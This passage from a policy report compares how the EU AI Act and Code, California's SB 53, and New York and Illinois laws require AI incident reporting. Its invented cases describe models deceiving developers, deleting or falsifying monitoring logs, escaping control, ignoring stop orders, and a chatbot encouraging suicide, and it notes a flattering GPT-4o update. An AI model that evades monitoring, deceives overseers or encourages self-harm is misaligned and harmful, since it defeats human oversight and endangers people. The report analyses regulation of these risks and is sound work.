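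Outsiders have little way of telling whether the signatories have put Commitment 9 into practice. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for public information on how leading developers report serious incidents and found none at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The companies may still have had procedures, since Commitment 9 does not require them to publish any. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal plans for AI safety incidents, with named leaders and staff on call. It also said it could return to an earlier version of a model worldwide, and had done so when an update made GPT-4o too flattering.

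Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to share information about exploitable flaws, threats to their models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. This could warn competitors, who would not see a confidential report to the AI Office. But the agreement is narrower than the Code, and the institute found it unclear how companies use it.

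### The draft guidance on high-risk systems

The Act already set deadlines for providers of high-risk systems, who report to national authorities under Article 73, but the providers wanted to know what the Act's terms meant. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September, with the form described above, and asked for comments by 7 November. It particularly asked for examples of how the duty would interact with other reporting laws (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

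The draft follows the OECD's work on incidents where possible and explains how a system can lead to harm "indirectly". In one example, an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the result and chooses the wrong treatment, and the patient suffers. The fact that a doctor made the final decision does not exempt the software company from reporting.

Critics objected that the draft assumes one system and one cause. In the medical example, an investigator can trace the patient's harm directly to the software. But suppose two companies supply AI systems that control large batteries on the same electricity grid. A small drop in supply makes both systems disconnect their batteries at once, and the combined effect damages the grid beyond quick repair. Each system worked as designed, so each company could examine its own product, find no fault and conclude that the other was responsible.

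The objection concerns the guidance more than the law. The Act covers an incident that a system "indirectly" leads to, even without a malfunction, so both battery companies may well have to report. But neither can see the other's logs, and each may be unaware that the other's system was involved, so the authority would have to connect the two reports. Guidance could help by making clear that companies should report suspected interactions with other systems and should not wait to find a single cause before reporting.

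A company that sold a hiring system built on its own model might have to report the same event twice, to a national authority under Article 73 and to the AI Office under Article 55, and the two reporting periods may start on different days. The guidance covers only Article 73, but Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* advises such companies to align their procedures where they can.

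The Commission intended the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, when Article 73 took effect, but it appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026.

### How the Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules

By then the guidance had become less urgent. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments meant to simplify the AI Act and give companies more time to prepare. The law that followed in 2026 delayed the main rules for sensitive uses, such as hiring and lending, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed the rules for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

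That June, Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, whose credit-scoring systems are on the list of sensitive uses, welcomed the delay. From August, banks still had to tell customers when they were interacting with a chatbot.

The Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk but not Article 73, so the reporting duty formally began on 2 August 2026. A bank could argue that its credit-scoring system is not legally high-risk until December 2027, so it has nothing to report under Article 73 before then. An authority might reply that Parliament and the Council would have postponed Article 73 too if they had wanted that result. The bank's argument seems stronger, because a duty on providers of high-risk systems needs a rule that identifies those systems.

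The delay does not affect Article 55 or the Code. If a bank's lending system wrongly refuses loans to thousands of people in 2027, the AI Act may therefore require a report only if the system runs on a general-purpose model with systemic risk and the model's developer finds out how the bank used it.

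## California's reporting duty, from the vetoed bill of 2024 to SB 53 and its copies

The EU built its reporting duty on product safety law, whereas California's lawmakers started from a short list of catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, and worked out what developers should have to tell the state about them. The governor vetoed their first bill in 2024. The second, SB 53, became law in September 2025, after the legislature shortened the list of events developers must report.

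### The incident clause in SB 1047

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, reached Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2024. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, and be able to shut the model down completely, before they began training it.

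SB 1047 defined an "AI safety incident" as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a *critical harm*. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting on its own in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. The incident had to take one of four forms:

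- a model acting on its own in a way that no user had requested
- the theft, leak, escape or malicious use of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- a critical failure of the controls on a model
- unauthorised use of a model to cause a critical harm or materially help someone cause one

The bill vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to report some incidents even if nobody had been hurt. For example, if a thief had copied the weights of a model that could plan an attack on a power grid, the developer would probably have had to report the theft even if the thief had not yet used the weights. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the state's Attorney General, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech, starting when they learned of the incident or reasonably believed that one had occurred.

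Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost. He argued that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, while the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even when it performed the most basic functions. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He did not mention incident reporting, so the veto is little evidence of his view on that clause. Industry had opposed the bill as a whole, and San Francisco Public Press reports that 165 companies and organisations registered opposition.

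### What the governor's working group recommended

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, how the state should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. It published its final report on 17 June 2025. Its near-term priorities included incident reporting, transparency and whistleblower protection, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

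The group used the medical term *adverse event reporting*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes the group's recommendation for a system that "combines mandatory developer reporting with voluntary user reporting", which is close to the hybrid CSET had proposed.

The group observed that in other fields, governments that monitor products after release learn of near misses and unforeseen hazards as well as injuries. It expected reports of AI incidents to narrow the gap between what companies and officials know, and to help them coordinate repairs. It also called such a system "a critical first step toward data-driven assessments" of whether regulation is worth its cost. This reasoning suited the governor, who had just vetoed a bill for lacking an empirical basis. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, later described SB 53's transparency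 rules as "evidence-generating policy", meaning that they would help the state decide what further rules it needed.

The report did not endorse any particular bill. Wiener and his allies still had to decide which events a developer must report, how quickly and to whom.

### How SB 53 narrowed between July and September 2025

Wiener's new bill at first covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May 2025, before the working group had finished. By 8 July the bill also included a reporting duty. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists three outside sponsors, as California calls the organisations that champion a bill: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The Secure AI Project argued that the bill took "exactly" the working group's approach, because developers would have to report a tightly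 defined set of incidents and the public could report them voluntarily.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, questioned the bill's 15-day reporting deadline, since New York's legislature had just passed a bill with a 72-hour deadline. It also questioned whether the Attorney General was the right official to respond to an emergency. Wiener agreed to require a warning within 24 hours to the police or another suitable authority when danger was imminent. He also agreed to lower the bill's threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

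Another July amendment would have added a fifth reportable event. Developers commonly set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A developer would have had to tell the state the first time one of its models reached such a threshold, which would have warned officials before anyone came to harm.

The final bill no longer included that category. Wiener's bill left the Assembly's spending committee on 29 August, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records further amendments on 2 and 5 September. The last set was so extensive that the privacy committee held a second hearing on 11 September.

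| Subject | Before the 16 July hearing | With the committee's July changes | As amended on 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Who receives reports | Attorney General | Attorney General | Cal OES |
| Theft of model weights, or unauthorised access to them | Always reportable | Always reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
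| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury, or financial or property damage | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test of that behaviour | Always reportable | Always reportable | Reportable only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
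| A model reaching a danger threshold for the first time | Not reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
| 24-hour warning of imminent danger | No | Yes | Yes |

The amendments of 5 September limited the duty to report weight theft to cases that cause injury, according to San Francisco Public Press. The July text already required developers to report loss of control only if it caused some kind of harm, and the September text removed property damage from the harms that count. If a model escaped its developer's control and wiped a university's research archive, the developer would have had to report it under the July text but would not have to under the law as passed.

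San Francisco Public Press also gives 5 September as the date the threshold fell from 100 to 50, but the official analyses show that Wiener agreed to this change in July. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which analyses the 2 September version, already gives the threshold as 50. It still names the Attorney General as the recipient of reports, so the move to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) came three days later.

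It is unclear who wanted the injury condition. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the newspaper that the changes followed discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. When the newspaper asked who had made particular edits, Wiener's office said it could not answer.

The legislature had some reason to narrow the July wording on weights, which covered any "unauthorized access". A developer might have had to report an employee who opened the wrong folder. But the legislature could have excluded trivial cases by limiting the category to theft. Woodside pointed out that someone who controls a stolen model can remove its safeguards through further training. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute thought that theft should be a "huge red flag" because it could lead to later injuries. A report that arrives after those injuries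 is too late to help the police recover the files or prepare for their use.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The law's four categories depend heavily on its definition of *catastrophic risk*. In the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

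- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere, from lawful activities of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

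A developer must report any of the following as a critical safety incident:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

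Some invented cases show how the definition works. All of them involve models above the 10^26 threshold.

| Event | Must the developer report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A spy copies a model's weights and sells them. | Not yet | Nobody has been hurt |
| The buyer removes the safeguards and uses the model to sabotage a chemical plant, injuring two workers. | Probably | The theft has resulted in bodily injury |
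| A model running a warehouse ignores an order to stop, and one of its robots breaks a worker's arm. | Probably | This looks like a loss of control, though the law does not define the term |
| A model acting alone steals $300 million from a bank. | Probably not | The loss is below $1 billion and nobody is hurt |
| During ordinary programming work, a model falsifies the logs its developer uses to monitor it. | Perhaps | The developer must decide whether the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
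| A chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a heart medicine, and the patient dies. | Probably not | An ordinary error does not fit any of the categories, even if it is fatal |

The heart patient's death would meet the EU's definition of a serious incident, and a company that had signed the Code would have ten days to report it. California's lawmakers were concerned with rarer and larger dangers, so SB 53 doesn't cover some events that most people would consider serious, such as a breach in July 2026.

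The category for materialised catastrophic risks is hard to interpret. Suppose a terrorist uses a model's advice to make a nerve agent and releases it in a railway station, but the ventilation works well and only three people die. Because the attack could have killed hundreds, one might say that a catastrophic risk materialised and did some harm, or one might say that the catastrophe did not happen. The committee's analyses describe catastrophic risks as those that "would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", which slightly favours the second reading, though a cautious developer would report the attack anyway.

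Deception is the only one of the four categories that requires no actual harm. It covers conduct inside the company that outsiders might never see, such as a model disabling the software that monitors it. The developer must also judge how much the conduct raises the risk of a catastrophe, so two developers whose models falsified the same kind of log could reach opposite conclusions about whether to report it.

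### Fifteen days, or twenty-four hours

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering the danger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that this warning does not replace the 15-day report to Cal OES.

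The 24-hour rule may apply less often than the committee expected. The committee's example was a developer that detects that its model has helped to develop a bioweapon. But the rule applies only when a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk. If the weapon has not yet hurt anyone, and the model has neither deceived its developer nor escaped its control, it is doubtful that a critical safety incident has occurred. Most developers would surely call the police anyway, but SB 53 may not require them to. The July text had the same problem.

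The mechanism that Cal OES sets up must ask for only four facts. For the warehouse accident, a report might read as follows:

| Required fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Date of the incident | 6 May 2026 |
| Why it qualifies | Loss of control of a frontier model caused bodily injury |
| Short and plain description | The model ignored an order to stop and kept moving robots. One struck a worker and broke her arm. |
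| Whether internal use of the model was involved | No, a customer was using it |

Unlike the final report under the EU's Code, California's form would not show why the model ignored the order or whether the same model runs other warehouses. A developer that learns more may send an amended report, but the law requires neither that nor a final report, so the state might learn the cause only if the developer volunteers it.

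In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected that even this was too rigid, because companies might not know all the facts within 15 days. They also wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. The objection to the deadline would be stronger if the report had to explain the cause, but a company that knows a loss of control injured someone should be able to give the date and a two-sentence description.

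The question about internal use matters because SB 53, unlike the EU's AI Act, has no general exemption for research or testing before release. If a developer loses control of an unreleased model in its own laboratory and the model injures a technician, the developer must report it. The exclusion for tests covers only deception, and only when the test is meant to elicit it. Without this exclusion, a developer that ran 500 trials to see whether a model would lie to its supervisors might have to consider a report each time the model lied.

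### Reports from the public

Anyone can use the Cal OES mechanism to report a critical safety incident, so a nurse who suspected that a model had caused an injury could report it without waiting for the developer. But Cal OES *must* review developers' reports and only *may* review those from the public, so the nurse's report could go unread. This makes the public half of the hybrid much weaker than the developers' half. The four facts also include the reasons the incident qualifies, which depend partly on how many computing operations went into training the model, and a nurse would be unlikely to know that.

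The developer's staff are better placed to know about incidents. SB 53 protects employees who tell the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people in the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The September amendments dropped contractors and limited the protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes most people who work at AI companies, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An accountant who overheard colleagues agreeing to hide an incident would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower laws.

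### Who may read the reports

Californians can normally request documents from their state government under the California Public Records Act. SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents, so a journalist who asked for one would not be entitled to it. The same exemption covers whistleblowers' reports and companies' assessments of the risks of using their models internally.

Cal OES or the Attorney General may send an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or a relevant state agency, after strongly considering any danger to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law does not provide for sending reports to other developers, so a rival whose model had the same weakness as the one in the warehouse would have to learn about it some other way.

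From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The committee expected the public to see it too. Anonymity may be difficult with so few companies. San Francisco Public Press counted five Bay Area companies covered by the law when Newsom signed it: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. If Cal OES reported a single loss of control in a year when only one of the five had been in the news for such an accident, most readers would guess which company it was. The office could avoid this by giving less detail, but other developers would then learn less from the report.

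Changing the recipient to Cal OES separated the office that collects reports from the official who enforces the law, the Attorney General. Cal OES also houses the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which coordinates the state government's work on cyberattacks, so it is a sensible place to report an AI emergency. But the Attorney General may still receive a developer's report and can sue that developer. California did not copy the American aviation scheme's promise to keep reports out of enforcement.

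The legislature may not have worked out what handling the reports would cost. When the bill still assigned them to the Attorney General, the state Justice Department expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year, for tasks that included enforcement. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses repeated that estimate for the final bill but gave no figure for Cal OES, which would receive the reports instead.

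### The separate summaries of internal risk

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send Cal OES summaries of the risks of using their own models internally. These summaries are easy to confuse with incident reports, which go to the same office, but they cover what might happen rather than what has already happened.

| | Incident report | Summary of internal-use risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends it | Every frontier developer | Only large frontier developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
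| What prompts it | A critical safety incident | The calendar |
| When it is due | Within 15 days of discovery | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| What it contains | Four facts about the incident | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Models above 10^26 operations that the public cannot use | Included | Included |

Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to write and test most of its code. In March, its safety team concludes that the model could probably disable some of the company's monitoring if it tried. That assessment belongs in the next quarterly summary. If the model disables the monitoring in April by deceiving the developer, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer has 15 days to report the incident. An official who had read the summary would understand the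 incident report much better.

The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish their assessments of internal risk on their websites. The September amendments require them only to send confidential summaries to Cal OES, which must limit access to staff with a specific need to see them. The trade associations still considered quarterly summaries unnecessary and worried that criminals or foreign governments might obtain them.

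The law requires a summary of "any assessment", so a company that had made no new assessment in a quarter might argue that it had nothing to summarise. But a large developer must also publish and comply with a framework that describes how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use. A company that promised monthly assessments in its framework and then stopped making them would break that part of the law.

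### Penalties and the federal alternative

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The September amendments lowered that maximum from $10 million. For a large company, $1 million is far less than the EU's maximum fine, which rises with turnover.

San Francisco Public Press divided the $1 million penalty by 50 deaths and got $20,000 per life. This is a little misleading, because the penalty is for breaking SB 53's rules, for example by hiding an incident, not for causing deaths. The victims' families could still try to sue under ordinary law. But a company that expected an incident report to bring lawsuits worth hundreds of millions of dollars might accept a $1 million penalty rather than report. Tsalidis thought even a low fine was better than none, since without one companies would have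 "absolutely no reason to comply". The trade associations called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty applies only to large ones. A start-up with $80 million in revenue that trained a model above the threshold would break the law by hiding an incident but face no fine under SB 53.

The state may also accept reporting under federal rules in place of its own. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it is meant to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk and its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The arrangement would work as follows:

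1. Cal OES adopts a regulation that names the federal standard.
2. A developer declares to Cal OES that it intends to follow that standard.
3. As long as the developer meets the federal standard, California treats it as complying with the state's reporting rules.
4. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also violates SB 53.
5. If the standard no longer qualifies, for example because Washington weakens it, Cal OES must withdraw the designation.

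The federal rule would not have to require reports to California. If every developer chose to follow it instead, Cal OES could receive no incident reports from them and might have little to put in its annual summary. OpenAI had asked Newsom for a broader version that would treat companies as complying with state rules if they followed federal or international frameworks. The law accepts only federal standards, so a report to the EU's AI Office does not replace one to California.

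### Which models the law covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes a model has systemic risk. The count includes later training as well as the original run. For example, if a developer used 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 4 × 10^25 to improve its reasoning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, and the law would cover the improved model.

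The law requires even the largest companies to report incidents only if they involve a frontier model, meaning one trained above the threshold. It encourages companies to report incidents involving their smaller models but doesn't require them to.

A model trained with less computing power might still be dangerous. SB 53 would not require a report if a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations escaped its developer's control and killed someone.

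The drafters had some warning of this. Newsom had made a similar point in his veto message, and the working group had concluded that computing thresholds might work best as an easy first filter for finding developers that deserve closer attention. The committee's amendments deleted the July bill's finding that 10^26 operations "captures the current frontier". The committee expected that more efficient training could lower the amount of computing needed to build a dangerous model.

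Earlier versions of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Under the enacted law, the California Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, which would have to pass another law to make them. The department must assess whether the definitions still fit and submit its recommendations by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. That may be difficult at present, because the reports that developers must publish with new frontier models don't have to state how much computing was used in training.

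The trade associations pointed out that other companies often modify a model after its developer releases it. If someone retrains a model with published weights to remove its safeguards, it is unclear whether the result still counts as one of the developer's frontier models. The associations asked the legislature to exempt substantially modified models, but the enacted text does not. The 15 days to report also begin only when the developer discovers an incident, and it might never hear of one involving a copy that runs on someone else's computers.

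### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, began closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required a report within 72 hours and covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The theft of a dangerous model's weights could therefore be reportable even if no one had used them. Fines for breaking the bill's transparency rules went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

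Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. New York now uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so stolen weights are no longer reportable until somebody is hurt. It kept the 72-hour deadline, which runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53 did.

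Illinois's SB 315 also adopts California's definition but sets its own deadline, authority and start date. A developer whose model injured someone might therefore have to report the same event to three states on different timetables. Because the states share a definition, the developer would have to decide only once whether the event qualified. But events missing from California's list, such as a theft or a $300 million robbery, don't have to be reported in New York or Illinois either.

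## What the laws took from the proposals and what they left out

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report a short list of serious events. CSET wanted a system to also collect near misses, milder harms and complaints from the public. CLTR wanted the British government to begin by reporting its own mistakes. The table compares CSET's design and CLTR's 2024 plan with SB 53 and the EU's reporting duty, treating the Act and the Code together.

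| | CSET | CLTR | EU Act and Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Organisations in every sector, for incidents that a law would define | Government bodies first | Providers of high-risk systems and of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models |
| Near misses | Compulsory | Wanted early warnings of larger harms | Only as background to a serious incident | Only deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk |
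| Reports from the public | Yes, through an easily accessible channel | Would first consult on who should take part | People may complain to national authorities about breaches of the Act | Yes, but Cal OES need not read them |
| Standard fields | Nine components, with technical documents | Perhaps an addition to the existing standard for public-sector algorithms | Nine items for models, and a separate draft form for high-risk systems | Four facts |
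| Public data | Summaries and trends | Perhaps reports on the government's own AI | No regular publication of reports | An anonymised annual summary for the legislature and governor, from 2027 |
| Independent investigation | A separate agency for significant incidents | A team inside a government department | None; the company looks for the cause | None |
| Sharing of lessons | Safety recommendations from the investigators | Lessons for all sectors from investigations | No duty to warn other developers | Reports may go to other American public bodies, but not to other developers |
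| Protection for those who report | Reporter's name optional | Would first consult on incentives | A report is not an admission of wrongdoing; whistleblowers have a channel to the AI Office | No retaliation against certain employees; no immunity for companies |

Both laws adopted compulsory reporting, the core of CSET's hybrid proposal, but neither created the independent investigator that Dixon and Frase wanted. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the company explains the cause of its own incident. If it blames a customer's strange instructions and overlooks a flaw in its training methods, the AI Office may question the explanation, but no outside body has to investigate further. California's law does not require the company to explain the cause.

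California also left out some of the advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned from a working group led by Li, Chayes and Cuéllar. The report suggested letting agencies share anonymised findings with other developers and widen the list of reportable events as they learned of new dangers. SB 53 gives Cal OES neither power. The report also warned that companies often disobey even compulsory reporting rules and suggested that legal protection for those who report might help, but the law offers companies no such protection.

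Cost may partly explain why the laws set up a smaller system. The working group cited an estimate that the federal scheme for reporting cyberattacks would cost billions of dollars over ten years, though it thought the benefits would probably be much greater. A state office that expects a handful of reports a year would need far less money, but a national agency that investigated AI accidents in every industry might not.

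### Three invented cases

Suppose a developer has signed the Code, sells a chatbot in Europe and California, and has trained all its models with more than 10^26 operations. It faces the following events:

- **A theft.** On 1 June the developer discovers that a contractor has copied the weights of its best model. Nobody has used the copy or suffered any injury.
- **A death.** A lonely man talks to the chatbot for several hours a night over seven months. The chatbot encourages his wish to die, and he takes his own life. The developer reads a newspaper story about him on 20 April and finds the conversations on 1 May.
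- **An evasion.** On 4 May engineers discover that an unreleased model, which writes code for the company, has been deleting log entries so that the monitoring software misses some of its actions. It has harmed nobody.

| | EU Act and Code | SB 53 | CSET's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Report by 6 June under the Code; the Act alone may not require it | No report until the theft results in death or injury | Uncertain |
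| Death | Report by 11 May, or by 30 April if the newspaper story gave good reason to suspect the chatbot | Probably no report | Compulsory if the law covers such deaths; the family could report it too |
| Evasion | Probably no report, unless the model copied its own weights, in which case by 9 May | Report by 19 May if the evasion demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Compulsory if it is a near miss, voluntary if it is a hazard |

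CSET's column has no deadlines because Dixon and Frase asked for prompt reports without setting a number of days. They also left later work to decide which incidents must be reported, so some of the answers depend on a law that hasn't been written.

CSET's definition fits the theft badly. Dixon and Frase describe an incident as harm that someone can link directly to the behaviour of an AI system, but the contractor did the copying here and the model's behaviour played no part. However, they criticised China's rules because these might miss attacks on AI systems, so they would presumably want the theft reported, at least through the voluntary channel.

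In California, the state might learn of the theft from an employee before the company has any duty to report it. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a critical safety incident more broadly in its whistleblower chapter, where a theft that leads only to property damage also counts. This definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects. An employee responsible for managing the risk of such incidents could tell the Attorney General about the stolen weights if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. She would have to judge that herself, possibly risking her job.

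It is hard to tell whether the chatbot caused the death, because the man may have been ill for years or have just lost his job. Seven months of conversations that encouraged him would probably give the company the reasonable suspicion that triggers a report under the Code. If he had mentioned his despair twice and the chatbot had given him a helpline number, the conversations probably would not.

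SB 53 probably does not cover the death, though the family's lawyer might argue that it does. The law does not define loss of control, so if the developer had trained the chatbot never to encourage suicide and it did anyway, the lawyer could call that a loss of control that caused a death. But this reading would make almost any fatal malfunction reportable, which is hard to reconcile with a law about catastrophes.

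The EU's reporting duty depends on harm, and the evasion has harmed nobody. The exemption for research before release might also apply. California's duty depends on whether deleting log entries raises the risk of a catastrophe. An engineer might think it does if the missing entries showed the model trying to reach the internet, but not if they showed only that it had skipped some tedious tests. Under CSET's scheme, a model's tendency to delete logs looks like a hazard, while an attempt to shut down a hospital's computers would be a near miss if it failed only by luck.

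The EU's rules are therefore stricter about the theft and the death, and California's are stricter about the evasion. Cal OES may pass a report to the federal government or to state agencies, but SB 53 does not mention foreign regulators. The EU's AI Office might never learn that a model deceived its developer in California, even if the company later sells the same model in the EU.

### How far the think tanks shaped the laws

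CSET and CLTR published their main papers on mandatory reporting in 2024 and January 2025, and the first duties for general-purpose models took effect in Europe in August 2025. This timing does not by itself show that the think tanks produced the laws.

The EU Act's reporting duty could not have come from the think-tank proposals, because the Commission proposed it in April 2021, three months before CSET's first brief on AI accidents and about three years before the CSET and CLTR papers. The EU's proposal evidently influenced the later papers instead. Dixon and Frase reviewed it and treated it as a sign of growing agreement on incident reporting, and Shaffer Shane told British ministers that the EU, along with the American and Chinese governments, already supported the idea.

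The Code is more likely to have drawn on the two papers, because its drafters worked from late 2024 to July 2025 and could have read both. Its nine items overlap with CSET's nine components, since both lists cover what happened, whom it harmed, why, and what the company did about it. But almost any accident form covers these topics. Shared unusual items would be better evidence, and the Code leaves out the more unusual parts of CSET's template. It has no item on whether the victims could have avoided the AI system, how unevenly the harm fell, or how the incident measures up against ethical principles.

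Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* reports that the Commission aims to align its draft guidance on high-risk systems with the OECD's framework wherever possible, and that the guidance names the OECD's incident monitor and common reporting form. Frase, of CSET, and McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, both contributed to the OECD's work. This gives them an indirect influence on the EU's rules, but so far the guidance is only a draft, and it does not cover Article 55.

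The link to CSET's proposals is easier to trace in California. The working group's report cites three CSET publications. It relies on two, from 2023 and 2024, to recommend combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. It cites the third, the January 2025 template, when listing the choices that designers of any reporting system must make, such as who reports and who receives the information. SB 53 cites the working group's report in its findings, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations. The public's right to send reports to Cal OES is therefore the part of either law that CSET can most plausibly claim credit for.

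Even there, the working group drew on sources besides CSET. It based its list of the benefits of reporting on a 2023 recommendation by the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advised the federal government. Some of the group's authors had helped write that recommendation. Alongside CSET's template, it cited a 2023 law review article on AI regulation co-written by Cuéllar, one of the group's three leaders. It also cited the federal cybersecurity agency's website, which accepts both mandatory and voluntary reports, as a working example of a hybrid system.

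CSET and the advisory committee had also disagreed about which harms should be reported, the question that mattered most to the scope of the law. The committee wanted reports of the most severe and concrete events, such as deaths. Dixon and Frase objected that this would leave out harms that are just as serious but harder to see, such as biased decisions. After receiving more than 60 comments on its draft, the working group put more emphasis in its final version on starting with a narrow definition, so that important reports would not get lost among too many others. SB 53 is narrower still and would not cover a biased hiring system, so California did not follow CSET's advice on this question.

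The working group's report lists neither CLTR nor the AI Incident Database in its references, and describes the OECD's monitor instead. The database may still have had some influence through CSET, whose 2024 paper used the database's figures to show that incidents were increasing. Frase sat on the board of the organisation that runs the database, and McGregor reviewed the paper before publication.

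Wiener's SB 1047 already contained an incident-reporting clause when it reached the governor in September 2024, before the working group existed, so the group did not give him the idea. SB 53's incident categories seem to come more from that clause than from CSET's template. The group's report may have helped the idea survive the veto of SB 1047, since the governor had asked for expert advice and would have found it awkward to reject a bill that followed it.

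Personal connections point to another proposal, the 2024 paper by Kolt and colleagues, as a possible source. Markus Anderljung and Thomas Woodside both co-wrote it. Anderljung became a vice-chair for the Code, and Woodside's Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also lists Anka Reuel, who co-wrote the California report, as a vice-chair.

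These connections show that a few people carried ideas between research and lawmaking, but not who wrote which clause. The most ambitious ideas, near-miss reports in the Code and reports of dangerous abilities in SB 53, appeared only in drafts. Researchers and advocates may have been better at getting ideas into drafts than at keeping them there once companies and politicians started to bargain.

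### Older laws and voluntary promises

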